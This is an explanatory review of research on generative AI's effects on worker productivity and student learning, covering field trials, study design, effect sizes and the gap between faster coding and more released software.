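# What generative AI does to productivity and learning at work and in school, and why the studies disagree

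## What the studies measure and how they compare people with and without AI

Generative AI is software that produces text, computer code or images in response to requests in ordinary language. The best-known example is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Since then, economists, psychologists and education researchers have studied how such tools affect workers and students, and have found both benefits and harms. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, found that customer-support agents at a software company resolved 15% more cases an hour with an AI assistant. But Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, found that experienced programmers took 19% longer over their tasks when allowed to use AI. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani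 and colleagues (2024), reports that high-school pupils who had practised mathematics with a ChatGPT-style tutor got exam grades 17% lower than classmates who never had it. Yet Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, report that undergraduates who could use AI while studying a new topic scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test they then took without it.

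All four results can be true at once. The people and the work differ, and so do the things the researchers measured.

### Speed, quantity, quality, output, pay and skill

The simplest measure is the time a task takes. Becker and colleagues had 16 programmers list 246 real pieces of work before a coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. Because the work was listed first, using AI could not change how it was divided into tasks. Many other researchers count lines of code or pull requests (bundles of changes submitted for colleagues to review). Becker and colleagues point out that such counts can rise with no more work getting done. A programmer with AI may write longer code that does the same job, or split one change into several.

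AI can also affect quantity and quality differently. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a running review of the field by the economist Alex Imas, describes three trials by Cui and colleagues with nearly 5,000 programmers. Those using an AI tool completed 26% more pull requests and ran 38% more builds, which are attempts to turn code into a working program, but the share of builds that succeeded fell by 5.5 percentage points. That could mean the code was worse, or that programmers had started to guess and check because each attempt took little effort. In the customer-support study, chats got shorter and agents handled more of them per hour, while the share of problems solved and customer satisfaction hardly changed, so the 15% is a gain in quantity at about the same quality.

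Someone has to grade the quality of essays and business plans. Contractor and Reyes gave each essay to three or four graders who did not know which students had used AI, and averaged their marks with a language model's. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) used only a language model, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, which scored every answer ten times. An outside researcher then regraded the answers using three other AI-assisted methods. Two of them agreed closely with the original scores, though the paper acknowledges that such similar methods might be expected to agree. If language models favour prose like their own, all of these AI graders would share that bias.

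Finished products, profits and pay are less direct measures of AI's effect on a task. A programmer who writes code twice as fast still waits for reviews and sits in meetings, as Imas notes, so a large gain on one task can become a small one for the whole job. Pay is the least direct measure, because the time saved may go into other tasks and wages change only when somebody renegotiates them.

The last measure is what people can do later without the tool. It can fall while every other measure rises, because people sometimes learn through the effort that AI saves them.

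### Finding a fair comparison

A person can do a task for the first time only once, either with AI or without it. Researchers therefore have to estimate what would have happened in the other case, and study designs differ mainly in how they do this.

In a laboratory task, everyone gets the same short assignment and chance decides who may use AI. Any study that assigns AI by chance is a randomised trial. With enough people, the two groups will be alike in talent, motivation and everything else, so researchers can attribute a difference in results to the tool. But the task may not resemble ordinary work. In a much-cited experiment by Peng and colleagues, programmers with AI built a very basic web server 56% faster than those without it. Becker and colleagues object that most software work is nothing like this, and that the model's training data probably included many such servers. Laboratory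 participants also know that they should use the tool and what to use it for, which people at work must find out for themselves.

A randomised field trial gives AI to a random selection of people in real jobs or classrooms. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, followed 7,137 workers at 66 large firms for six months. Half received Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant inside the email and document programs they already used. Use was voluntary, much as when an office normally adopts new software, and the average worker with a licence used it in 41% of the weeks. The researchers, several of them at Microsoft, had records of hours spent on email, meetings attended, the number of documents created and how long each took to finish, but they never saw what people wrote. They could therefore show that workers with Copilot spent less time on email, but not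 whether anyone got more useful work done.

Studies can randomise tasks or whole classes instead of individuals. Becker and colleagues randomised tasks, so each programmer worked both with and without AI, and differences in talent largely cancelled out. But nobody in such a study stays without AI, so it can't measure lost skill. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) randomised whole classes, some of which got AI teaching aids at once and others a term later. Randomising classes suits a tool that a teacher builds into a course, but it also means that the exam results in this trial of 7,200 students are based on 44 class-terms.

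Firms seldom assign new software at random. More often they introduce it in stages, and researchers use the staff who are still waiting as the comparison. The customer-support study used a staggered rollout like this. Two trainers could take only a limited number of agents each week, and managers chose who went first. The managers seem to have chosen stronger agents. Those who later got the assistant were resolving 2.0 cases an hour before they had it, against 1.7 for agents who never got it. With the assistant, the figure rose to 2.5. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used a method called difference-in-differences. They compared each agent's change over time with the change among agents without access in the same months, adjusted for growing experience, and estimated a gain of 0.3 cases an hour. Simply comparing 2.5 with 1.7 would have given 0.8. The method assumes that without the AI, both groups'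 results would have changed by the same amount. Researchers can use data from earlier months to show that this is plausible, but they cannot prove it.

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) used the same logic on a much larger scale. They surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations about their use of chatbots, linked the answers to official monthly records of earnings and hours, and compared users with non-users before and after ChatGPT appeared. Two years after its release, they could rule out average effects on pay or hours larger than 2%. Linking a survey to payroll records covers whole jobs and actual pay, which laboratory experiments cannot do. But the workers chose for themselves whether to use chatbots, and the records don't measure output. A worker may get 10% more done and earn the same, so this result doesn't contradict the 15% gain in customer support.

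### How large is an effect?

Suppose a school offers an AI tutor to 100 randomly chosen pupils and not to 100 others. On a later test, the first group averages 64 points and the second 60. The 4-point difference is the effect of access, averaged over everyone who got the offer, including pupils who never opened the program. If only half of the pupils offered the tutor used it, and the offer did nothing for the rest, users gained an average of 8 points.

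Real studies show the same gap between the effect of access and the effect of use. In Contractor and Reyes's trial, the effect of access was 7.2 points, and the estimated effect for students who used AI was 10.4, because only about 70% of those with access used it. In the Copilot trial, access cut time spent on email by 1.3 hours a week, while Dillon and colleagues put the saving at 3.6 hours for people who used the tool in at least half the weeks. The 3.6-hour estimate attributes the whole saving to these regular users, so it is too high if occasional use also saved time. A college deciding whether to permit AI needs the effect of access, because it can allow a tool but can hardly force students to use it.

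Whether 4 points is a large difference depends on how much scores vary. The standard deviation measures this spread. Where scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people score within one standard deviation of the average. If the standard deviation in the invented school is 20 points, then 4 points are 0.2 standard deviations, which researchers can compare with results from other tests. For scale, Contractor and Reyes cite a median effect of 0.10 standard deviations across 747 randomised trials of educational programmes. But an effect measured this way can change because the spread of scores changes. In their own trial, the students' lead shrank by almost half in a week, from 7.2 points to 3.9, but only from 0.28 to 0.21 standard deviations, because scores on the second test were less spread out.

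Chance also causes error, because another draw of 200 pupils would have given a somewhat different gap. Researchers express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval. If they repeated the study many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. For the invented school, the interval runs from about −1.5 to 9.5 points, so the tutor may have helped a great deal or done slight harm. With 1,000 pupils in each group and the same averages, the interval would shrink to between 2.2 and 5.8, and the school could be fairly confident of a gain. Li and colleagues report a gain of 0.32 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.59. Their AI teaching aids probably helped, but the data are consistent with anything from a barely noticeable gain to a very large one.

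Researchers can narrow the interval by combining studies in a pooled analysis, or meta-analysis, which averages many results and gives more weight to the precise ones. Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 other experiments on AI and learning and got 0.19 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.29. Other pools give much higher figures. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, cites one of about 0.7 for performance with ChatGPT and one of 0.42 for mathematics education. The researchers who compiled the mathematics pool warn of substantial publication bias, which means that disappointing results tend to go unpublished. Averaging does not correct this bias. It also doesn't help when studies address different questions, and some pools combine work done with AI and tests taken without it.

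Results also depend on what people with AI are compared with. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026) describes a pooled analysis of 106 experiments in which people with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Pooled analyses often include too few studies of each kind to explain why results differ. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* (2026) detected no significant difference by discipline, course length, type of task or model version, but that is weak evidence that these factors make no difference.

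### Assisted and unassisted performance

Suppose a pupil solves 9 of 10 problems with AI and 4 of 10 once it is taken away, while a classmate who never had AI solves 5. The AI seems to help a lot if the teacher compares 9 with 5, and to do a little harm if she compares 4 with 5. Both comparisons are correct. The first measures assisted performance, which is how well someone does while AI is available, and the second measures unassisted performance, which is the usual test of learning.

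If the pupil could solve 3 problems before the course, she has learned something, though less than her classmate, and her lower score doesn't mean she forgot anything. Comparing two children also can't show what caused the difference, because she may have been weaker from the start. Researchers need to compare groups assigned at random.

Contractor and Reyes's trial shows how easily the two quantities can be confused. Students who could use AI handed in essays that graders rated 0.34 standard deviations higher. Part of that gain came from text the AI wrote, and nobody could tell how much from the first essay alone. So a week later everyone wrote another essay without AI. The group that had used it before still scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, though that estimate is uncertain because there were only 205 students. The delay also helps because, as Riva and colleagues caution, when people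 lose a tool and are tested minutes later, a poor result may reflect lost motivation as well as lost learning.

Cognitive offloading is psychologists' term for using a tool to do mental work that people would otherwise do themselves. A shopping list is a harmless example. Riva and colleagues distinguish offloading a task from offloading the practice that builds a skill. An experienced accountant who has AI search a ledger for an error saves an afternoon, but a trainee who does the same may miss the practice that would have taught her how such errors arise. The ledger is equally correct in both cases, so an employer who looks only at finished work cannot tell them apart. AI companies have much the same problem. Fan observes that their records of millions of conversations include no later test of what users can do alone.

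This resolves part of the conflict among the four opening results. The support agents and programmers had access to AI while researchers measured their work, but the pupils and undergraduates were measured without it, so faster work in a call centre isn't evidence against worse exam results in a school. It doesn't explain why the agents sped up with AI while the programmers slowed down, or why the pupils' and undergraduates' results moved in opposite directions when measured without it.

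### Four readings of the evidence

The evidence can be read in four ways. The first is that AI raises workers' output, and raises it most for the least experienced. The second is that AI speeds up single tasks, but little of the time saved turns into more finished work. The third is that AI help weakens learning, because people let it do the work that would have taught them something. The fourth is that AI can teach well, as long as it explains and gives hints instead of giving the answer.

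## The case that AI raises workers' output, most of all for the less experienced

For decades, computers mostly benefited skilled workers. A program could do a task only if someone had specified every step, so computers took over routine work such as data entry and bookkeeping, and made people who could program or analyse data more valuable. Brynjolfsson and colleagues expect generative AI to work differently, because language models learn from examples instead of instructions. If the examples come from skilled people, a model can learn habits they could not easily explain, such as when to ask a customer another question before suggesting a fix. A company can then use the model to share those habits with all its staff, and those who lacked them have the most to gain.

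In this view, AI raises output on tasks that suit it, and raises it more for weaker and newer workers than for the best. This levelling effect would narrow the gap between workers.

### Faster work, and sometimes better work

For *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang (2023) recruited 453 college-educated professionals online, including marketers, grant writers, consultants and managers. Each did two writing tasks typical of their occupation, such as a press release, a short report or a delicate email. Between the tasks, a random half signed up for ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, and were told they could use it for the second. The other half signed up for an unrelated program, so that both groups had the same extra work. Experienced people from the same occupations graded the texts without knowing who had used AI, and most participants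 were paid a bonus for better grades.

Without ChatGPT, the second task took 27 minutes on average. Access to ChatGPT cut this by 11 minutes, or 40%, and raised the quality of the texts by 18%, or 0.45 standard deviations. The effect of actually using it was probably larger, since a fifth of the people offered ChatGPT didn't use it and 10–20% of the comparison group did. Noy and Zhang also made some participants spend exactly 15 minutes on each task, to see whether AI improved the writing when nobody could save time. Grades in this group were 0.33 standard deviations higher with ChatGPT, but the group was small and the result could be due to chance.

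The customer-support study covers real work over many months. The company introduced its assistant mainly between autumn 2020 and the following winter, two years before ChatGPT came out, using the older GPT-3 model. While agents chatted with small-business owners about problems such as payroll or lost passwords, the assistant suggested replies and linked to technical documents. The average chat, previously 43 minutes long, became almost 4 minutes shorter, and agents handled more chats at once. Most of the 15% gain appeared in the first month, and it lasted until the data ended. Customers also asked to speak to a manager about a quarter less often.

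Software companies have supplied evidence that combines ordinary work with random assignment. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, analysed the three trials in Imas's review, which Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer had run to decide how widely to adopt GitHub Copilot. This tool suggests code as a programmer types, and is a different product from the Copilot in Microsoft's office programs. The developers carried on with their normal work. The 26% rise in pull requests among those who used the tool has a wide 95% confidence interval, from about 6% to 46%. The single trials were less precise still, as the intervals implied by their standard errors show:

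| Trial | Dates | Rise in pull requests among users | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | September 2022 to April 2023 | 27% | 2% to 53% |
| Accenture | July to December 2023 | 18% | −19% to 55% |
| Electronics manufacturer | September to October 2023 | 54% | −30% to 138% |
| All three combined | | 26% | 6% to 46% |

The combined figure gives more weight to more precise trials, so Microsoft's trial accounts for almost two thirds of it. Two weeks after the invitation, only 8.5% of the developers offered Copilot in that trial had signed up. Reminders in February 2023 raised the figure to 42.5%, but in April the company gave the tool to everyone else, which left little time for a comparison. Accenture also abandoned an earlier trial after layoffs hit 42% of the participants. That trial's very rough estimate was a 39% fall in pull requests, and including it would lower the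 combined gain to 21%. Coding assistants of that period therefore probably raised this measure of output, but the gain could have been anything from slight to very large.

The trials give no clear sign that the code got worse. The share of successful builds fell, but mostly at Accenture. At Microsoft it hardly changed, and the share of reviewers who approved a given pull request rose by about 10%.

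### Why weaker workers gained more

In Noy and Zhang's comparison group, people who wrote well the first time tended to write well the second time. The correlation between their two grades was 0.41, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Among people offered ChatGPT, the correlation was only 0.14. In this group, those with low first grades gained one to two points on a seven-point scale and finished about 10 minutes sooner. Those with high first grades saved about as much time, but their grades stayed the same.

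The grades moved closer together because nearly everybody was submitting ChatGPT's writing, not because the weaker writers had learned to write like their stronger colleagues. A third of the people offered ChatGPT said they had handed in its first answer unchanged. Just over half said they had edited the text, but on average they worked for only 3.3 minutes after pasting it in, and longer editing did not lead to better grades. Noy and Zhang also sent the graders unedited ChatGPT answers, and ChatGPT users scored no higher than these.

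Customer support agents used only 38% of their AI assistant's suggestions on average and wrote the rest of their messages themselves. Brynjolfsson and colleagues split the agents into fifths based on their speed, success rate and customer ratings before they got the assistant. With it, the weakest fifth resolved 36% more cases an hour. The strongest fifth had no significant gain, and their success rate and customer ratings fell slightly. Among equally skilled agents, those in their first month gained 0.7 cases an hour, while those with more than a year in the job gained nothing. New agents who had the assistant from the start resolved 2.5 cases an hour after two months, a level that agents without it took eight to ten months to reach.

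The gap between strong and weak agents would narrow somewhat in such data even if the tool did nothing, because agents tend to do better after an unusually bad few months and worse after a lucky run. To check for this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues plotted the output of strong, middling and weak agents before and after they got the assistant. Output rose in all three groups, whereas the strong agents' output should have dropped if luck had produced the pattern.

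The company that built the assistant had trained it on past chats and given extra weight to those of top performers, so it could plausibly have passed on their methods. Several findings fit this explanation:

- Agents who followed the most suggestions in their first month gained close to 25%, while those who followed the fewest gained 10%. Agents chose for themselves how many to follow, however, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.
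- The assistant saved the most time on moderately rare problems, where chats became 14% shorter. An agent may seldom have met such a problem, but the assistant had plenty of examples from other people's chats. On the most common problems, which even new agents know how to solve, the saving was about 10%.
- Weak agents began to write more like strong ones. The researchers used software that scores how similar two texts are in meaning, with 1 for identical meaning. The similarity between the two groups' messages rose from 0.55 to 0.61. For comparison, one agent's messages from different months scored 0.67.

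When the assistant was briefly out of order, agents who had used it still worked faster than they had before it was introduced. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call the comparison of texts only suggestive, since messages also change when customers ask about different things. These findings make it likely that the assistant spread good practice, but they don't separate the effect of the top agents' habits from that of a language model's general ability to write fluent English and find the right document quickly. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines, and their English became more like that of native speakers, which may also have helped.

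A plausible explanation for the slight decline among the best agents is that they accepted suggestions that were good enough instead of thinking of something better. They followed more suggestions over the months, even though the quality of their work had slipped. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, also found signs that AI can disrupt the way top agents work. If the best agents stop working out their own answers, weaker agents could eventually suffer too, because the assistant learns from the best agents' chats and would have fewer new solutions to pass on.

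Among programmers, the evidence for levelling comes only from Microsoft, the one company that supplied data on seniority. Cui and colleagues found larger gains among recent hires and junior staff, but call this evidence suggestive. By the end of the data, 82% of developers with shorter service had tried the tool, against 72% of those with longer service. This difference in uptake alone would narrow the gap in a company that offers the tool to everybody, even if it helped all its users equally. Cui and colleagues also cite a study of entrepreneurs in which the strongest gained the most, so levelling is not a general rule.

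### Work that people could not do before

AI might also let people take on tasks they have no training for. Brosch, Langer and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial with 673 final-year IT apprentices at 12 German vocational schools (*Task Expansion with Generative AI*). Germany sets the apprenticeship curriculum nationally, so the researchers could tell which tasks went beyond it. Each apprentice did one task from the curriculum and two that entry-level software or network engineers would normally do. A random half had ChatGPT Pro accounts, while the others worked without the internet, as they would in their final examinations.

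On the two tasks beyond the curriculum, apprentices with AI earned 26 to 31 percentage points more of the available marks. Across all three tasks, scores roughly doubled with AI. Part of the gain came from apprentices who would otherwise have left a hard task blank, but among those who handed something in, the ones with AI also scored higher. The comparison probably overstates AI's benefit on the job somewhat, because a technician without AI can still search the web.

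After each task, the apprentices answered four questions about the material without the AI. Those who had used it for the task understood the material at least as well as the others, and better on several tasks, so they had not simply copied answers without understanding them. But the questions came right after the work, and they didn't measure what the apprentices would remember a month later or whether they could do a similar task alone.

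AI extended what the apprentices could do, but it helped most on the task they had trained for, with a gain of up to 44 points. Apprentices whose self-rated skill with AI was above the median generally gained more, while previous schooling made no consistent difference.

People in companies usually ask a colleague when a problem is outside their own training. Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026), in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, tested whether AI can take the colleague's place. In 2024, 791 professionals at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble spent a day developing ideas for real problems in their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in a pair, with or without a tool based on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Expert judges rated the proposals without knowing how they were produced.

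Compared with people working alone without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, individuals with AI 0.37 higher, and pairs with AI 0.39 higher. One person with AI therefore did about as well as two people without it. AI also widened the range of ideas people had. When working alone without AI, researchers tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones, but with AI the two groups' proposals were about equally technical.

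The proposals written with AI were more than twice as long, but length does not seem to explain their higher ratings. Among participants without AI, longer proposals did not get better ratings, and the short ideas that people listed at the start of the day were already better with AI. People with AI were worse at choosing among their own ideas. They picked the best of their five ideas about 37% of the time, compared with about half the time for pairs without AI. The final proposals written with AI were still rated higher because the ideas people had with AI were so much better on average.

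Dell'Acqua and colleagues also looked separately at employees who seldom work on new products. Pairing two such employees without AI brought almost no improvement, but giving one of them AI raised the score by 0.32 standard deviations. A pair without AI gained as much when at least one member regularly developed products. The researchers conclude that AI can stand in for an experienced colleague's guidance. Their figures don't show AI narrowing a gap between the two groups, though. The groups scored almost the same when working alone without AI, and people who regularly developed products gained at least as much from AI, 0.43 standard deviations.

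### Did the tasks suit the tool?

The strongest objection to this case is that most of the studies covered work that AI does unusually well, and many lasted only a few hours. Noy and Zhang acknowledge much of this. Their tasks called for clear and fairly generic writing, which ChatGPT does best. The tasks didn't require factual precision or knowledge of a particular company, and a short prompt could explain each one. In an office, instructions are often vague, and an employee may gain more from being seen to work hard than from finishing early. The apprentices' tasks also came with set instructions. The Procter & Gamble workshop lasted one day, and most of the people it brought together did not know each other.

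Brynjolfsson and colleagues explain that customer support suits AI well because the same problems recur, the company keeps a record of every chat, and its product changes slowly. Where products change quickly, an assistant that learned from old chats might give outdated advice. The researchers also cite an experiment in which management consultants did better on some tasks with GPT-4 but could do worse on tasks beyond its abilities.

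Noy and Zhang reply that the gains were large enough to persist under less favourable conditions. Their participants saved 11 minutes on a 27-minute task, so they could have spent several minutes checking facts and still finished early. Newer versions of ChatGPT also make fewer factual errors. Two months later, 42% of those who had tried ChatGPT in the experiment had used it in their jobs in the past week, compared with 27% of the others. About a third of those who did not use it said it was not useful in their work, mostly because it lacked information about their customers or products.

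The workplace studies provide a better answer, because they found gains outside exercises that researchers designed. The support company sent each chat to whichever agent was free, whether or not the question suited the assistant, and the gain lasted for months. The programmers at Microsoft and Accenture worked on whatever their jobs required, also for months. But these studies have weaknesses too. Managers chose which support agents got the assistant first, and the programmers' results are very imprecise. The support company also ran a randomised pilot with about 50 agents, which gave similar results. However, the records of its comparison group are missing, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues had to compare the agents who got the assistant with everyone else who lacked it.

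Supporters of this view disagree about whether the experiments overstate the gains. Noy and Zhang expect the direct gains in ordinary jobs to be somewhat smaller than those in their experiment. Dell'Acqua and colleagues think their results may understate the gains, because few of their participants at Procter & Gamble had much practice with AI.

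## The case that time saved on tasks does not become more finished work

In most jobs, AI speeds up only some of the steps. A programmer's code needs testing and a colleague's review before customers can use it, and somebody has to act on a market report before it has any effect. Supporters of this view accept that AI saves time on many tasks, as the trials with writers, support agents and programmers found, but they doubt that much of this saving leads to more finished work. For that to happen, the other steps have to keep up, and workers have to use the freed time to produce more. Greg Jennings, an engineering executive at the software company Anaconda, told the trade publication IT Brew that programmers now write code much faster but can't do many of the other steps any faster. The same article cites a survey of 1,528 software professionals by GitLab, which sells tools for managing those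 other steps. Of those surveyed, 85% said that AI had shifted the bottleneck away from writing code.

### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

Suppose a software project takes 100 hours, 30 of them for writing code, and AI halves the coding time. The project now takes 85 hours, so output per hour rises by about 18%, because 100 divided by 85 is about 1.18. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the other 70 hours would remain, and output per hour would rise by about 43%.

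The gain shrinks if AI adds work elsewhere. Suppose colleagues used to spend 20 of the 100 hours on review and now need 30, because there is more code or it is harder to follow. The project then takes 95 hours, and the gain falls to 5%. If they need 40 hours, the project takes 105, 5 more than without AI.

These sums assume that people can switch between steps, but often they cannot. Suppose a team's programmers write 10 changes a week and its reviewers can check at most 12. If AI doubles the number of changes written, the team finishes only 12, a gain of 20%, and eight unchecked changes join the queue every week. Speeding up coding further will not help the team finish more changes until it adds reviewers or lets AI do some of the reviewing.

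The 18% gain also depends on the 15 freed hours going into the next project. If no project is waiting, or if people prefer to do the same work with less effort, the company gets no more software for a week's pay. Customer support is different, because one agent handles a chat from start to finish and another customer is usually waiting. This may be why the support agents' faster chats led to more resolved cases.

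### What office workers do with the time they save

Dillon and colleagues' trial of Microsoft's Copilot at 66 firms covered both work that people control alone and work that they share. Regular users saved 3.6 hours a week on email, or 31% of the 11.7 hours that the average participant had spent on it before. They also dealt with email in fewer, longer blocks, which gave them about four more hours a week of uninterrupted time. They seem to have finished documents 5–25% faster, but they didn't write significantly more of them. Time spent in meetings did not change, although people used Copilot in meetings more than anywhere else.

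Workers can change how they answer email on their own, but they need their colleagues' agreement to shorten a meeting. The typical worker with a licence had only one close colleague who also had one. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a companion paper, suggests that automatic notes and summaries can also make meetings more useful, so people may move more work into them, such as brainstorming, instead of spending less time in meetings.

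Dillon and colleagues could not see what people wrote, so these results do not show that workers wasted the hours they saved. The researchers found much the same pattern among workers who had more colleagues with licences, and concluded that changing shared work takes time and effort across a whole organisation.

In Denmark, the average time saving was much smaller, at 3% of working time, or about an hour in a 37-hour week, according to *Study* (Rowe, 2025), a news article about an earlier version of Humlum and Vestergaard's paper. A saving this small makes the lack of any effect on pay less surprising. If workers produced 3% more and received half of the gain, they would earn 1.5% more, but the researchers could only rule out average effects above 2%.

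Humlum and Vestergaard found no detectable change in earnings, compared with non-users, even among workers who said that chatbots saved them over an hour a day, which is more than 13% of a Danish working day. The same was true of people who used chatbots daily, and of those whose employers encouraged use and provided both a company chatbot and training. Workers may overestimate how much time they save, but 97.7% of users also said that chatbots had not affected their pay.

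Among users, 85% said they put the saved time into other tasks, about 30% spent more of it on the task they had sped up, and fewer than 10% took extra breaks or leisure. They could give more than one answer. But some of the other tasks exist only because of AI. Of the new AI-related tasks that workers described, 35% involved checking AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance, and another 26% involved fitting the tools into the workplace. One in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot also reported new work, mostly monitoring and responding to their students' use of AI.

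Some of this effort may pay off later, as when a law firm writes a policy that helps its staff use AI safely. But detecting AI-written homework only helps teachers get back to where they were when they could assume that students wrote their own work. Humlum and Vestergaard cannot tell how much of the new work is of either kind, or whether employers produced more in total, because their data on company finances end in 2022.

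Figures for whole workplaces and economies don't measure finished work either. Humlum and Vestergaard found that Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not change their total hours of employment relative to others, and they could rule out effects larger than 2%. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) compares occupations over three years and links exposure to AI with about 12 more minutes of work a week, no detectable change in employment and about 2% higher real hourly pay. The pay estimate is the least robust of the three. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) also reports higher earnings in exposed occupations, with little or no effect on unemployment. But it cites American payroll data in which employment fell by around 6% among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs.

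### From lines of code to software that people use

Software production leaves a record at every stage, so it is a good place to look for a bottleneck. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together. They counted output in six units: lines of code, files, commits (sets of related changes saved together), pull requests (commits submitted for review), projects (all the code for one piece of software) and releases (numbered versions ready for use).

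The researchers looked at three generations of AI tools. Autocomplete suggests code as a developer types. Supervised agents write and edit code while the developer watches, and autonomous agents take on a whole task and come back with a pull request. To estimate each tool's effect, Demirer and colleagues matched its users with similarly active developers from a year earlier. The table shows how much output had risen 21 to 30 weeks after developers started using each tool:

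| What is counted | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | about 1,630% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not measured | 30% |

Together, the tools raised commits by 180% but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. How much of a gain carries through to later stages depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. At 0, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Above 1, plenty of one can largely make up for a shortage of the other.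 The researchers estimate it at 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for the human work of checking and assembling it.

Suppose AI multiplies the output of one stage by G, while human effort at the next stage stays the same. With the researchers' estimates, the output of the next stage is multiplied by

(0.75 × G⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Here 0.75 is the weight of the previous stage's output, 0.25 is the weight of human effort, and the powers follow from the elasticity. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. Applied stage by stage, the formula predicts gains of 54% in files, 30% in commits, 19% in pull requests, 13% in projects and 9% in releases, close to the figures in the first column of the table. The researchers chose the weight and the elasticity to match these same figures, so the close fit does not independently confirm the model. They call the model highly stylised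 and the estimates suggestive.

The formula also implies that the next stage cannot grow by more than 59%, however large G becomes. Even unlimited code would therefore have a modest effect if people still did everything else unaided. But AI can help with later stages too. Supervised agents raised the number of files changed by 187%, far above that limit, and autonomous agents raised pull requests more than commits because they create pull requests themselves.

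Even a released program may go unused. Between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps appeared on Apple's App Store each month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 appeared in April 2026. Yet the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months, a rough measure of use, stayed about the same. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. Downloads of new Android apps were also roughly stable, while downloads of new Chrome browser extensions continued to fall. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether many of the added apps are poor, or whether they are as good as the old ones and people have no more time to discover and try them.

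Their developers also chose when to start using AI, and people often try a new tool at the start of a busy period. The researchers therefore applied the same method to Docker, a software-packaging tool that doesn't use AI. Its new users made 23% more commits in the long run, so busy periods could explain some of the AI effect, but hardly most of it. The result for releases is less certain than the one for commits. Among supervised agents, only Claude Code was followed by a clear rise in releases, of 29%. The estimates for GitHub's and OpenAI's agents were close to zero.

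In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a blog post named after the paper, muratbuffalo (2026) objects that economists are imposing a "production hierarchy" on messy, non-linear work. Releases are an awkward final measure because a team that publishes a new version every second Friday will show no gain in releases, even if each version contains more improvements. The app-store figures avoid this problem, but they leave out software that companies write for their own use or sell to other companies.

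### A company that doubled its pull requests

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, provide the strongest evidence against a tight bottleneck. They studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineering productivity, measured by merged pull requests per engineer, within a year. The researchers had records of 802 developers. Active developers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

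The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers did not raise this count by cutting their work into smaller pieces. The number of pull requests that added features or fixed bugs rose faster than the total. Developers worked about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change, a sign that something had gone wrong, did not rise.

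AI's share of the doubling is less certain. The main difference-in-differences estimate by He and colleagues is a gain of 46%, of which about 12% came at once and the rest as developers used AI more. But productive developers may use AI more because they have more to write. Two other statistical methods gave average effects of only 14% and 18% for starting to use AI, neither significant at the usual 5% level. The remainder of the doubling reached everyone at the same time, and could be due to better AI models, AI reviewers or something unrelated to AI.

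This company's results and the GitHub figures conflict less than they seem to. Demirer and colleagues also found that pull requests more than doubled, but the gains shrank between pull requests and releases, and again between releases and use. He and colleagues had no data on those later stages, and they acknowledge that their checks do not show the value of the added code.

The bottleneck view predicts a queue at review, and the company's pull requests did grow faster than its pool of reviewers, 3.1-fold against 1.5-fold. The company kept up mainly by having software do the checking. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers left written comments on 21% of pull requests, down from 39%. Outside this company, 77.8% of respondents in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey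 with 239 valid responses, reported more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common.

A company can therefore relieve a bottleneck by automating it, and the steady share of reversals suggests that quality did not suddenly collapse. However, reversals would not reveal undiscovered security holes or code that becomes harder to maintain each year. The company's monthly spending on Claude Code, its main AI tool, also rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. Output per hour can therefore improve much more than output per dollar.

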